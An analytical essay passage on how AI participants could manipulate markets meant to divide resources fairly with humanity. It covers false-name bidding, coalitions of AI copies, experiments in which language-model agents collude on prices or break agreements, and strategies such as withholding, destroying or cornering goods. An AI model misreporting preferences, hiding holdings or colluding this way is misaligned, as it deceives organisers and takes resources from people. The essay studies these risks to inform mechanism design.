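The investment bank Salomon Brothers used false names in auctions of US government debt in 1991. The Treasury tried to keep any one bidder from becoming too large by letting each ask for at most 35 percent of an issue at any one yield (the rate of return on the debt), though it did not give bidders equal budgets.

*In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), a Securities and Exchange Commission order against three Salomon executives, describes Salomon's bids in the Treasury's auction of $9 billion of five-year notes on 21 February 1991. Salomon bid for $3.15 billion in its own name, exactly 35 percent of the issue. It also submitted two bids of the same size in the names of two customers, Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, neither of which knew about them. The Treasury filled 54 percent of each bid, so Salomon received $1.701 billion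 from each, or 56.7 percent of the issue in total.

Paul Mozer, who ran the bank's government trading desk, then told a clerk to write tickets for fictitious sales of the notes to the two customers and back to Salomon at the same price. The bank would normally have sent the customers confirmations of these trades, but Mozer had the clerk stop them.

Officials noticed something odd only because another bank, S.G. Warburg, had happened to bid for $100 million at the same yield. Warburg and Mercury belonged to the same holding company, and the bid in Mercury's name was already at the limit, so the two affiliates together appeared to exceed it. The Treasury let both bids stand but looked into whether the firms should count as one bidder. In April, still unaware that one of the bids was false, it decided that they should and told Mercury that it would treat all of the holding company's subsidiaries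 as a single entity.

Mozer received a copy of that letter, told Mercury that a clerk had made an error, and admitted to his superior that the bid was unauthorised. Senior executives agreed to inform the government but did not do so for months. Meanwhile Salomon submitted false bids in two more auctions, this time by adding $1 billion to one customer's genuine order and $500 million to another's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Salomon Bros. Fined $27.8 Million* (1992), the SEC charged that the bank had been involved in ten false bids since August 1989, worth $15.5 billion in total.

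Even an accurate list of names would not have shown how much of an issue Salomon controlled. The SEC found that Salomon received 42.3 percent of the two-year notes sold in May 1991, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the bank effectively controlled 94 percent because it had financed its customers' purchases.

The Department of Justice also accused Salomon of taking part in a coalition, alleging that from June 1991 the bank and other firms agreed to coordinate their trading in the May notes. Those firms were real participants with positions of their own, so the department treated the agreement as a breach of antitrust law. It dealt with the false bids under the laws against false claims to the government. Salomon settled all the charges for $290 million. Of this, $27.8 million was for the antitrust case (Department of Justice, *Judge Approves $27.8 Million Justice Department Antitrust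 Settlement With Salomon Brothers*, 1992).

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Treasury afterwards announced a rule requiring confirmation of large winning bids that dealers placed for customers. Such a rule works when the names belong to independent firms, because a firm like Mercury could have told the Treasury that it had never placed the bid. A participant invented by an AI would confirm whatever the AI wanted, so an organiser would need another way to check that it was real.

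### Clones and offspring

People might one day multiply too. In the 2026 debate about dividing space resources, one proposal was to leave most of them unallocated and assign them later through a competition or civic process. One reader objected that people would break such a process by cloning themselves, or by having offspring very quickly and making sure, perhaps secretly, that the offspring shared their aims. The proposal's author replied that an entity's clones could count as part of that entity, and thought that forcing other offspring to share a parent's aims would raise serious human rights concerns.

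Counting clones as one participant removes the reward for cloning. But a human clone would be a separate person, much like an identical twin. If two such people had to share a budget, each would be guaranteed only half as much as their neighbours, although neither had done anything wrong.

The rule is morally easier to defend for AI copies that have no separate interests, but it is harder to apply. Copies of a model diverge as they collect different memories, and a developer can also make them differ by slightly retraining one. A rule that covered only exact copies would therefore be easy to evade, but one that covered everything derived from the same model could merge agents that work for rival owners and have opposing goals. Price impact depends on whether participants choose their reports jointly, and coming from the same model is only a rough guide to that.

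The reply about offspring has a similar weakness. Parents can shape their children's aims without force, and the result would be a coalition of people who are all fully entitled to their budgets.

### What a coalition can gain

Huang and colleagues worked out how much such a coalition can gain in an equal-income market with linear values. Suppose *c* participants choose their reports together and everyone else reports honestly. The members cannot all more than double their utility, but one member can get nearly *c* + 1 times its honest utility without any other member losing.

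The proof extends the argument for a single liar, whose new bundle would have cost at most two budgets at the honest prices. A coalition of *c* members starts with *c* budgets' worth of goods, and by the same reasoning its new goods would have cost at most 2*c* budgets at those prices. When the members were honest, each already got as much utility per token as it could, so an extra budget's worth of goods adds at most 100 percent of a member's honest utility. If no member loses, the members' percentage gains therefore add up to at most 100*c* percent. A coalition of ten has at most 1,000 percent to share. It could give each member 100 percent, or give everything to one member, whose utility would then be 11 times what it was before.

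A coalition can come close to both limits. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 participants and 1,000 goods, with one unit of each good. Ten participants are AI copies that value all the goods equally. The other 990 are people who value 990 of the goods equally and have no use for the last ten. If everyone is honest, each participant can end up with one good, and everyone has a utility of 1.

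Now suppose the copies pretend that they don't want the last ten goods either. All 1,000 participants then compete for the other 990 goods, and each gets 0.99 units in total. Nobody claims to want the last ten, so they are practically free. If the organiser gives one to each copy, every copy has a utility of 1.99. If nine of the copies instead take only 0.01 units each, which brings their utility back to 1, the tenth copy gets the remaining 9.91 units and has a utility of 10.9.

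The organiser could refuse to give unclaimed goods to the coalition. But one copy could report a tiny interest in them, buy them all for almost nothing, and pass some on to the others.

#### Copies that share one goal

The limit of 2 is the right one for a coalition of self-interested members who cannot compensate each other, since each must gain something to have a reason to join. The limit of *c* + 1 is more relevant if members will help as long as they lose nothing. Copies that share a single goal might help even at a loss to themselves. In the example, nine copies could give everything they had to the tenth, which would then have 19.9 times its honest utility.

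Such copies, though, care about what they achieve together, so the gain to any one of them matters little. However they divide the goods, their combined utility rises from 10 to 19.9, a factor of 1.99. This equals 2 minus their share of all the money, which is the limit that Chen and colleagues proved for a single buyer. Identical copies with a common goal are therefore best treated as one participant with a large budget, and their gain is smaller than the figure of *c* + 1.

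In markets like this one, the harm to outsiders grows with the coalition's share of the budgets. When 10 of the 1,000 participants are copies, the copies nearly double their utility and each person loses 1 percent. With 500 copies, 500 people and 500 goods that only the copies wanted, each copy's utility would rise by only 50 percent, but each person's would fall by half.

The equal-income market still resists coalitions better than two well-known alternatives. In one, participants take turns picking indivisible goods. In the other, Probabilistic Serial, all participants "eat" their favourite remaining goods at the same speed. Huang and colleagues proved that under either method, every member of a coalition can simultaneously gain by a factor of almost *c* + 1.

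### Trading after the market closes

An honest person never envies another participant's bundle when the market closes, but members of a coalition may trade with each other afterwards. Suppose two people and two AI copies, each with one budget, divide 2 hectares of land and 2 megawatts of electricity. The people want only land, while the copies value a hectare and a megawatt equally. If everyone is honest, each person gets a hectare and each copy gets a megawatt.

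If both copies claim to want only land, all four participants get half a hectare each, and each copy also gets a megawatt for almost nothing. The people lose half of their land but still envy nobody, because every bundle contains half a hectare.

One copy then trades half a megawatt to the other for half a hectare. The first now holds a whole hectare and half a megawatt, and the second holds a megawatt and a half. Neither copy has lost anything by its own valuation, and each can now specialise. But each person has half a hectare and would much rather have the first copy's bundle. Nobody could have bought that bundle in the market, because a hectare alone costs two budgets.

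The people had already lost their land when the copies lied, so the swap took nothing from them. It only made the loss detectable by the envy test. An auditor who compared individual bundles would find envy only after the swap, but one who treated the two copies as one participant would have found it earlier, because together they already held a hectare and 2 megawatts.

AI agents trade with each other when they have something to trade and a way to trade it. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six initially identical agents into simulated worlds that lasted 25 days. The agents needed energy to keep running and could earn it by solving security puzzles, but there were only three puzzles a day. Nobody told them what economic strategy to follow. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, they made 86 transfers of energy, including loans and help for agents that were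 about to run out. They also traded votes for access to work.

The same experiment suggests that identical agents do not automatically act as a single agent. In half of the worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to assign the puzzles. The elected agents gave themselves considerably more puzzles than elected agents received when a computer assigned them at random, and their groups became more unequal. Agents that began as copies thus ended up with different interests. In two of the 12 worlds, the agents made no transfers.

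### Whether AI agents coordinate

If copies have separate goals, each would rather the others moved their tokens to land to make electricity cheaper. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Copies that share a goal or a controller don't face it, but the rest would have to find some way to cooperate.

#### Cooperation between similar agents

A copy might cooperate because it reasons that its fellow copies, being so similar to it, will probably do the same. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with nine language models. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and then had it play a prisoner's dilemma once.

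Six of the models always defected when told the similarity was 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when told the similarity was 80 percent, but never when told it was 100 percent. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoffs and showed little concern for the common good.

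Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, the case that matters for a market. A theorem by Kundu and colleagues helps explain why. They assume that a player who considers changing its strategy expects each of the others to make the same change with probability *b*. In an equilibrium with *n* players, a player's payoff can then be lower than if everyone played the best common strategy, by up to 1 − *b*^(*n* − 1) of the range between its highest and lowest payoffs. If *b* is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1 percent of the range with two players, but can be as much as 63 percent with 100.

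#### Sellers that keep prices high

Most other evidence comes from experiments with sellers. Sellers collude by keeping prices high, whereas a coalition of buyers wants low prices for the goods it mainly buys. But both kinds of collusion depend on participants giving up an immediate advantage because they expect others to do the same.

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that two simple learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs set prices repeatedly and learned only from their own profits. If one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while before both returned to the high price. The programs needed very long training, however, and competitors could easily exploit them.

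Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Across 42 runs, the agents generally priced above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist controlling both firms would have. Profits were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more.

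To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation was part of the cause. In a later version of the paper, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for bidders in auctions.

#### Where collusion breaks down

Later experiments have reproduced these high prices in some conditions and failed to do so in others. Using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

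| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion became stronger with a third seller but almost disappeared with five. A difference in model size hardly affected it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

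*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that four sellers can collude strongly, depending on the model they run on. Lee used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and measured profits on a scale from 0 for competition to 100 percent for monopoly. Four Claude agents reached 79 percent and four Gemini agents 72 percent, but four DeepSeek agents reached only 24 percent. GPT agents gained nothing over competitive profits because their prices rose above the monopoly level and never stabilized. Both studies found that four DeepSeek agents colluded only moderately, so their results may conflict less than the headline findings suggest.

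Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion in Lee's experiment. Among the mixed markets, only those with one agent from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. When models were mixed, the one that did most to keep prices high earned less than the two it colluded with, because they priced slightly below it. Unlike separate owners, copies with a shared goal would have no reason to resent these unequal earnings.

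Prices also depend on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reproduced the high prices when agents saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and set a new price every round. They then gave agents only summaries of past results and had them choose a pricing plan for 25 or 50 rounds at a time. In a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, prices fell close to the competitive level. In further tests, summarising the history and hiding rivals' prices appeared to make the most difference. Most conventional learning programs also ended up near competitive prices in that market, though some needed millions of rounds.

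Agents may break even explicit agreements. The safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and made the most money.

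#### Buyers that bid less

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on buyers that comes closer to the equal-income market. Agents running on Gemini Pro bid for a resource that the organiser divided in proportion to their bids, which is how the equal-income market divides each good when buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets. With two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2, selfish bidding would lead both to bid 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, each would still get half of the resource, with a net gain of 0.9.

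The agents learned to lower their bids together over ten rounds, but only after they were told in the prompt how this would benefit them and how they could signal, reward and punish. Agents told to maximise their immediate gain bid selfishly. In larger groups, the agents could cooperate only if they saw each other's bids rather than just the total.

Cooperation is also simpler in that game than in an equal-income market. The bidders could keep the money they didn't spend, so they all benefited from bidding less. Leftover tokens in a Fisher market are worthless, and if every member of a coalition cut its spending on everything by the same proportion, the members would only get fewer goods. To benefit, they would have to shift tokens from the goods they mainly want to other goods, and agree on how many to shift.

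On this evidence, thousands of separately owned agents seem unlikely to arrive at a profitable joint lie on their own. Collusion is already fragile among four or five sellers, and it often depends on each seller seeing what the others do. The experiments are much less reassuring about copies that pursue one goal, because nearly all of the failures to collude came from agents with separate profits to protect.

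#### Many agents on a few models

Millions of people now use personal AI agents, and most of these agents run on models from a few companies. Kundu and colleagues note that agents that deal with each other often belong to the same model family, partly because users want one of the few most capable models. If such agents reported preferences to an equal-income market, each would spend a different person's legitimate budget, so a check for false names would not flag them.

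Similar reports are harmless in themselves. If a million agents honestly describe a million users who all want electricity, the price of electricity should be high. The danger is that a shared model could make all its agents shade their reports in the same direction. Nobody would need to negotiate this or punish defectors, because a developer could cause it with a single update.

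## Withholding and cornering when participants own goods

In the markets described so far, the organiser holds the pool of goods until the prices are final, and participants hold only tokens. Some proposals, such as the space plan in *AI 2040*, would instead give people the goods themselves, or claims on them, and let them trade. If everyone starts with an equal share of every good, honest trade still produces the same division as equal tokens. But owners can also hide their goods, refuse to sell them or destroy them, which nobody can do with tokens.

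### Gaining by holding goods back

Suppose the AI and humanity each own half of the electricity and half of the land. With the tastes from the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, the AI spends 80 percent of the value of its goods on electricity and 20 percent on land, and humanity does the reverse. If neither hides any goods, land and electricity trade one for one. The AI sells 0.3 of the land for 0.3 of the electricity and ends up with 0.8 of the electricity and 0.2 of the land.

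Now suppose the AI reports its tastes truthfully but declares only 0.29 of the land, keeping the other 0.21 off the market. Land becomes scarcer, and its price rises to 1.5 times that of electricity. Measured in electricity, the AI's declared goods are worth 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.29 = 0.94. It spends 80 percent of this on 0.75 of the electricity and the rest on 0.125 of the land. Including the 0.21 it withheld, it has a third of all the land.

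| Share of all land the AI keeps back | Price of land, in electricity | The AI's electricity | The AI's land | The AI's utility | Humanity's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.629 | 0.578 |
| 0.21 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| 0.30 | 1.92 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.629 | 0.525 |

The AI does best in the third row, where the outcome is the same as that of its best lie about its preferences in the token market. With two sides, humanity always ends up with the bundle it would choose at some set of prices, and the AI gets the rest, so withholding can't beat the best possible lie. Unlike lying, though, withholding works even if the organiser knows everyone's true preferences.

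The economist Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that the problem extends beyond markets. Under any method of exchange that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their own goods, some participant will sometimes gain by misstating what it owns (Lahiri 2005, *Manipulation via Endowments in a Market with Profit Maximizing Agents*).

#### Destroying goods and giving up claims

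An owner can sometimes gain even by destroying some of its goods. In the earlier Leontief example, the AI needs two units of electricity for each unit of land, and humanity needs two units of land for each unit of electricity. Suppose each again owns half of everything, and the AI burns a fifth of its land. Humanity can't use electricity in place of land, so land, which had the same price as electricity, becomes seven times as expensive. The AI now trades 3 percent of the original land supply for 23 percent of the electricity. Its utility rises by 10 percent, and humanity's falls by 20 percent.

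Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg published a starker example in 1974. One trader owns 20 units of one good, another owns 10 units of a second good, and both have the same tastes. After honest trade, the first trader has 4 units of its own good and 2 of the other. If it throws away half of its 20 units before trading, it ends up with 5 of each good. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, mentions destroyed crops and false reports of oil reserves as well-known examples of such manipulation.

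Two partners can gain if one of them gives up its claim to the pool. In an example from Thomson (2012), *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (with the goods renamed), three participants divide 240 units of electricity and 240 of land, and two of them mainly want electricity. With three equal shares, those two get 190 units of electricity and 70 of land between them. If one of them renounces its share, the remaining two participants divide the pool. The remaining partner then gets 195 units of electricity and 101 of land, which it can split with the one that left. They gain because the price of electricity falls from three times the price of land to a quarter of it. The price only moves this much if participants hardly change the proportions of goods they use when prices change. The same approach works with tokens, so two AI copies could gain by declining one of their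 budgets, and a check for false names would not catch them.

#### Which is easier to hide?

Lahiri thinks people are more likely to misstate what they own than what they want, because a profitable lie about preferences is hard to calculate, whereas people routinely hide assets from tax authorities. Polak argues the opposite, because an inspector can check goods but not preferences, and hidden goods can be expensive to store.

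Lahiri's argument is weaker than Polak's for a superintelligent AI. Inspection would work better for land than for data and computing power, which are much easier to hide. In an ordinary market, though, inspection may not help at all, because an owner can openly refuse to sell.

### When lying has no upper limit

The limits on what a liar can gain in token markets disappear when participants bring their own goods, and Polak's examples show how.

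In Polak's Cobb-Douglas example, with the goods renamed, the AI owns all the electricity and values both goods equally. Humanity owns all the land and would spend, say, 1 percent of its income on electricity. If the AI is honest about its preferences, it sells half of its electricity for 1 percent of the land, and its utility is √(0.5 × 0.01) = 0.07. If it instead claims to want no land, the price of land falls to zero, and so does humanity's income. Humanity then can't buy electricity, and with Cobb-Douglas preferences, land is worth nothing to it without some electricity. Polak's solution gives everything to the AI, whose utility rises to 1, or 14 times what it gets by being honest. This factor grows without limit as the share of income humanity would spend on electricity shrinks.

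This can happen because prices determine what everyone's goods are worth. In a token market, the AI can raise the prices humanity pays for particular goods but can't reduce humanity's budget. When humanity's income comes from selling land, a fall in the price of land can eliminate that income.

The unlimited gain in this example, however, appears only when the price of land is exactly zero. If the AI reports even a tiny interest in land, it gets exactly 1 percent of the land whatever else it reports, and it can gain at most 41 percent. Polak's examples for linear and Leontief preferences have a different weakness. Many different prices would balance supply and demand in those markets, and the gain depends more on which ones the organiser picks than on the participant's lying. In the Leontief example, the participant even makes the same report both times.

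For Cobb-Douglas preferences, Polak shows that the gain is again limited if everyone owns at least a little of every good and every good has at least one participant who claims to want it. These conditions keep all prices and incomes above zero. With two goods, the gain is at most a factor of 1.445, the same limit as in token markets. With more goods, the factor is at most the number of goods, and an example with three goods reaches 1.50.

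Participants are better protected when each owns an equal share of every good. Each participant's income is then the same fraction of the total at any prices, as it would be with tokens, so the token limits apply in full. The risk is greater when ownership is specialised, for example if AI companies own the power plants and people own the land.

### Market power depends on the amount traded

Even with equal shares, the AI must trade to get the mixture of goods it wants, and trading gives it a reason to move prices. Research on tradable pollution permits shows how strong this reason is. A government issues a fixed number of these permits, and firms buy and sell them. Hahn (1981) modelled a permit market in which one firm can move the price and all the others are price-takers. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1984)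 developed the analysis further.

Suppose the large firm starts with *Q*₀ permits and ends up with *Q*. If it buys one more, it pays the price *P* and also pushes up the price of all the others it is buying. Its best choice therefore satisfies

value of one more permit to the firm = *P* + (*Q* − *Q*₀) × (rise in price per permit bought).

A price-taker would ignore the last term. For the large firm, that term disappears only when the firm neither buys nor sells, and then it behaves like a price-taker however big it is. If it starts with too few permits, it buys fewer than it would in competition to keep the price down. If it starts with too many, it sells fewer to keep the price up. Hahn proved that the total cost of reducing pollution rises as the firm's initial allocation moves away from its competitive holding in either direction.

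With straight-line demand curves, the distortion is exactly proportional to this distance. Let *Q** be the firm's competitive holding, *a* the slope of its own demand curve and *b* the slope of everyone else's combined demand curve, both taken as positive numbers. Then

*Q* − *Q** = (*Q*₀ − *Q**) × *b*/(*a* + 2*b*),

and the price differs from the competitive price by *b* times this amount. If the slopes are equal, the firm closes only two thirds of the gap between its initial and competitive holdings.

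Applied to AI, the formula shows a weakness of equal shares. They create the most market power when the AI and humans want very different things, which is also when they have the most to gain from trade. As with tokens, an AI with the same tastes as humanity has no reason to move prices, here because it already owns the half of everything that it would hold under competition. If it would hold 80 percent of the electricity under competition, it has to buy 30 percent to get there, and with equal slopes it would stop buying at 70 percent.

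One remedy would be to give the AI its competitive holding from the start. But to calculate this, the organiser would have to know the AI's preferences, which the AI would have a reason to misreport. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, notes that regulators rarely have such information about firms, and that politics would interfere even if they did. Hahn also pointed out that if all firms start with what they will eventually hold, few of them trade, and a reliable price is slow to emerge.

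### Buying up a critical good

Later trade can be unfair even if the goods were first divided fairly. Once people can sell their shares for ordinary money, a rich AI can try to corner a good by buying most of the supply.

Suppose people own rights to 80 units of water for the coming year. They would use *Q* units at a price of 100 − *Q*, so water costs 20 per unit. The AI needs no water, but it quietly buys all the rights for 1,600. The sellers accept because they expect to buy back the water they need at about the same price. Instead, the AI sells only 50 units, at 50 each, for 2,500 and leaves the other 30 unused. It makes a profit of 900, while people lose the equivalent of 1,950. Their loss exceeds the AI's profit because they go without 30 units that were worth between 20 and 50 each to them.

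The AI can raise the price without owning all the water. If it bought 60 units for 1,200 and other owners sold the remaining 20, it would profit most by selling 40 units. The price would still double to 40, and the AI would make a profit of 400.

The plan fails if people expect it. Nobody who expected a price of 50 would sell at 20, and buying all the rights at 50 would cost 4,000. Montero describes the same difficulty in a model of permits that firms can store for later use. A large firm and a group of small ones have identical costs, but one side starts with the entire stock. If the small firms own it, the large firm has to buy from them, but they anticipate later price rises and hold on to their permits, so it can lower the initial price by only about 4 percent. If the large firm owns the whole stock, it raises the initial price by 55 percent.

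An AI that wanted to corner a good would therefore benefit from secrecy while buying. It could buy through many agents or under false names, much as Salomon Brothers used its customers' names to hide its bids. Reselling the good might not be its only motive. Montero discusses firms that buy permits partly to raise the costs of competitors who need them, though he doubts this motive would be easy to detect in trading data. An AI that competed with people to sell services could similarly buy up electricity they needed.

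### Is ordinary competition enough?

In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 paper defending markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib argue that early concentration of ownership tends not to last. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to whoever will pay most, innovative firms replace stagnant ones, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. They add that if these forces are not enough, governments can break up large firms, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

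Standard Oil is weak evidence that competition alone suffices, because the government intervened. U.S. Steel, which the courts declined to break up, is a better example. But both companies faced rivals about as capable as their own managers, and a superintelligent buyer might not face such rivals.

Although new firms can drill new wells, they can't create more land or galaxies, so entry into markets for such goods has to come from rival buyers. A second AI bidding for water rights would make them more expensive to corner. As in the token market, though, rivals protect people well only if they are similar in size and act separately. Goldstein and Salib expect new firms to replace those that stagnate, so the protection also may not last if one AI innovates faster than everyone else.

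Trade alone doesn't ensure that people keep what they need. If the AI is rich enough, it may outbid them for water that matters much more to them than to it. Goldstein and Salib recognise that willingness to pay can differ from welfare, and they rely on taxes and transfers to correct this, which requires a government that can tax the AI.

**Substitutes.** If desalination could provide unlimited water at 30 per unit, the AI in the example could charge no more than 30. It would sell 70 units, and its profit would fall from 900 to 500. But this helps people only if someone other than the AI can supply the substitute. Goldstein and Salib point out that owning a resource gives nobody a monopoly on ideas for using it. Rockefeller had no such monopoly, but a superintelligent AI might be the economy's best inventor as well as the resource's owner. It could then keep the substitute off the market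 or charge 50 for it too.

Substitutes may also fail to restrain a large buyer that wants to keep prices low. In Montero's model, such a buyer can hold down the price of an exhaustible resource only by delaying the switch to a substitute. If the buyer would gain nothing from switching, it can keep the price low indefinitely.

Under antitrust law, breaking up a company helps because the parts then compete. If a court divided an AI's copies among ten companies, but the copies kept the same goal and continued to coordinate, the market would still have one large buyer. Regulators would also have to find out which holdings belonged together in time to act before the AI finished buying, and the government would have to remain independent of the AI. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that institutions may need radical changes, and warn that easily copied AI voters could break the political system.

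Their argument is much stronger if the future has several AI systems of similar ability, separate owners, and governments that can still enforce the law. They consider this more plausible than a future ruled by a single AI. They object that permanently locking in values would require one institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, which they regard as a strong assumption.

Their objection to dividing resources equally is less persuasive. They argue that very small holdings are expensive to combine, because a buyer has to negotiate with many owners and any of them can hold out for a higher price. They prefer medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first. But they also predict that AI will make negotiating and enforcing agreements much cheaper. If so, small holdings would become easier to combine, and an equal first division would cost much less than they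 suggest.

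## Finding profitable manipulations by computer

A participant large enough to move prices may still not know how to profit from moving them. In the linear example, a lie only slightly different from the AI's best one lost it most of its utility. Designers of equal-income markets have hoped that the difficulty of finding a profitable lie would keep most participants honest. Researchers have tested whether it does in university course allocation, with mixed results.

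### What a liar has to know

In markets where buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets, a participant's best misreport depends only on how many tokens everyone else spends on each good. If the same participants met every year, an AI could estimate that spending by multiplying last year's price of each good by the supply and subtracting what it spent itself. It could then find its best misreport with a short calculation.

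Without that information, an AI could guess in which direction to lie but not how far. In 2020 the economists Troyan and Morrill defined an "obvious manipulation" as a misreport whose best possible outcome is better than the best from honesty, or whose worst possible outcome is better than the worst from honesty. Even participants with limited cognitive ability can recognise such a lie, according to *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025).

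In the two-buyer Cobb-Douglas example, an obvious manipulation is for the AI to claim that it wants little electricity. This works best if humanity wants no electricity. The AI could then spend 1 of its 10 tokens on electricity, still get all of it, and have a utility of 0.86 instead of the 0.70 it would get by being honest. But humanity actually spends 2 tokens on electricity, so the same report would lower the AI's utility by 40 percent.

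Lying profitably is harder when goods come in whole units and people care about combinations of them. Many sets of prices may then work about equally well, and a liar has to predict which one the organiser's software will choose.

### Equal budgets for university courses

Seats in a course are indivisible, so an exact equal-income market may not exist. If Alice and Bob have equal budgets and both want the last seat in a course more than anything else, no price will sell it to exactly one of them, because both will buy at any price they can afford and neither can buy at a higher one.

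In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed an approximate version in which students get slightly different random budgets and the number of seats sold may differ slightly from the number available. He proved that such prices always exist, however complicated the students' preferences are. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2018) gives his limit on the error. Each course's error is the number of seats by which it misses its capacity, ignoring empty seats in free courses. The square root of the sum of the squared errors is at most √(*kM*/2), where *M* is the number of courses and *k* is the most that one student can take. With 50 courses and at most five per student, the limit is about 11 seats, whether there are 500 students or 50,000.

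Students report their preferences, and software finds the prices and gives each student the best schedule they can afford. Wharton and Columbia Business School have adopted the method, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2026).

Budish's proof does not show how to find the prices. Othman and his co-authors proved that finding them is "PPAD-complete", as is finding Nash equilibria. Computer scientists do not expect any method to solve such problems quickly in every case. This seemed to protect the market, because a liar would have to find the prices again for each lie they considered.

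The large-market theorems gave another reason for confidence, because they show that the mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. But Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* that this guarantee gives a real school almost no assurance, because it requires students to greatly outnumber the possible types of student. A type is a complete ranking of all possible schedules. With 50 courses and five per student, there are about 2.1 million schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 12 million digits. In practice students fill in a simpler form, but the possible types still far outnumber the students.

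### Searching for lies

Budish and colleagues therefore looked for profitable lies by experiment. They first needed a much faster way to find prices. Their algorithm starts with every price at zero and works out which schedule each student would buy. It then raises the prices of oversubscribed courses, lowers those of undersubscribed ones, and repeats.

The main innovation is that the algorithm also adjusts budgets. Each student starts with a random budget between 1.01 and 1.03, and at every step the algorithm looks for budget changes of at most 0.01 that bring demand as close as possible to supply. On one large problem, it filled the courses without error in less than a minute, while the previous commercial software had not finished after four hours. The hardest problems used to take a fleet of cloud servers a day, but a laptop can now solve them in under an hour.

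Adjusting budgets in response to students' reports could reward lying, so the algorithm includes an envy rule. It ranks students by their initial random budgets, and no student may envy anyone ranked lower.

The program searches for profitable lies one student at a time, starting from the student's real report, which gives each course a weight. It multiplies or divides one weight by a fixed factor, from 2 to 16,000, and recomputes the whole market to see what the student would get. After trying this for every course, it keeps the most profitable change and repeats the process from there until no single change helps, a method called hill climbing.

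With 50 courses, each step compares 100 changes. The program tries each change with five random draws, so it must solve the market about 500 times per step. If solving the market once took a day, one step for one student would take more than a year. Budish's earlier check had covered only examples with two students and four courses.

The simulated student has one of two levels of knowledge. In one version, the student knows exactly what everyone else will report, but not the random budgets. In the other, the student knows only what kinds of people attend the school, and the program redraws the other students at random from the real ones each time. Real students would know less than the simulated student in either version.

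Five draws give a noisy estimate of a lie's gain, so the researchers tested each promising lie on up to 100 more. They discarded those whose gains were not statistically significant and tested the rest on another 100 draws. They also ran the search on the draft that Harvard Business School uses to assign courses, which earlier research had shown to be manipulable.

The table gives the number of profitable lies at three business schools, with the average utility gain in brackets. The researchers devised the contested envy rule as a repair after seeing the other results.

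| School | What the student knows | No envy rule | Original envy rule | Contested envy rule | Harvard's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school, about 150 students | Others' reports | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| | Types of student | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy League school, about 500 students | Others' reports | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| | Types of student | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
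| Another school, about 500 students | Others' reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| | Types of student | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

At two of the schools, the search found almost no profitable manipulations in any version of the equal-budget market. The researchers are not sure why the Ivy League school was different, but they note that two of its courses were so popular that each cost more than some students' entire budgets.

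### A lie that the designers had missed

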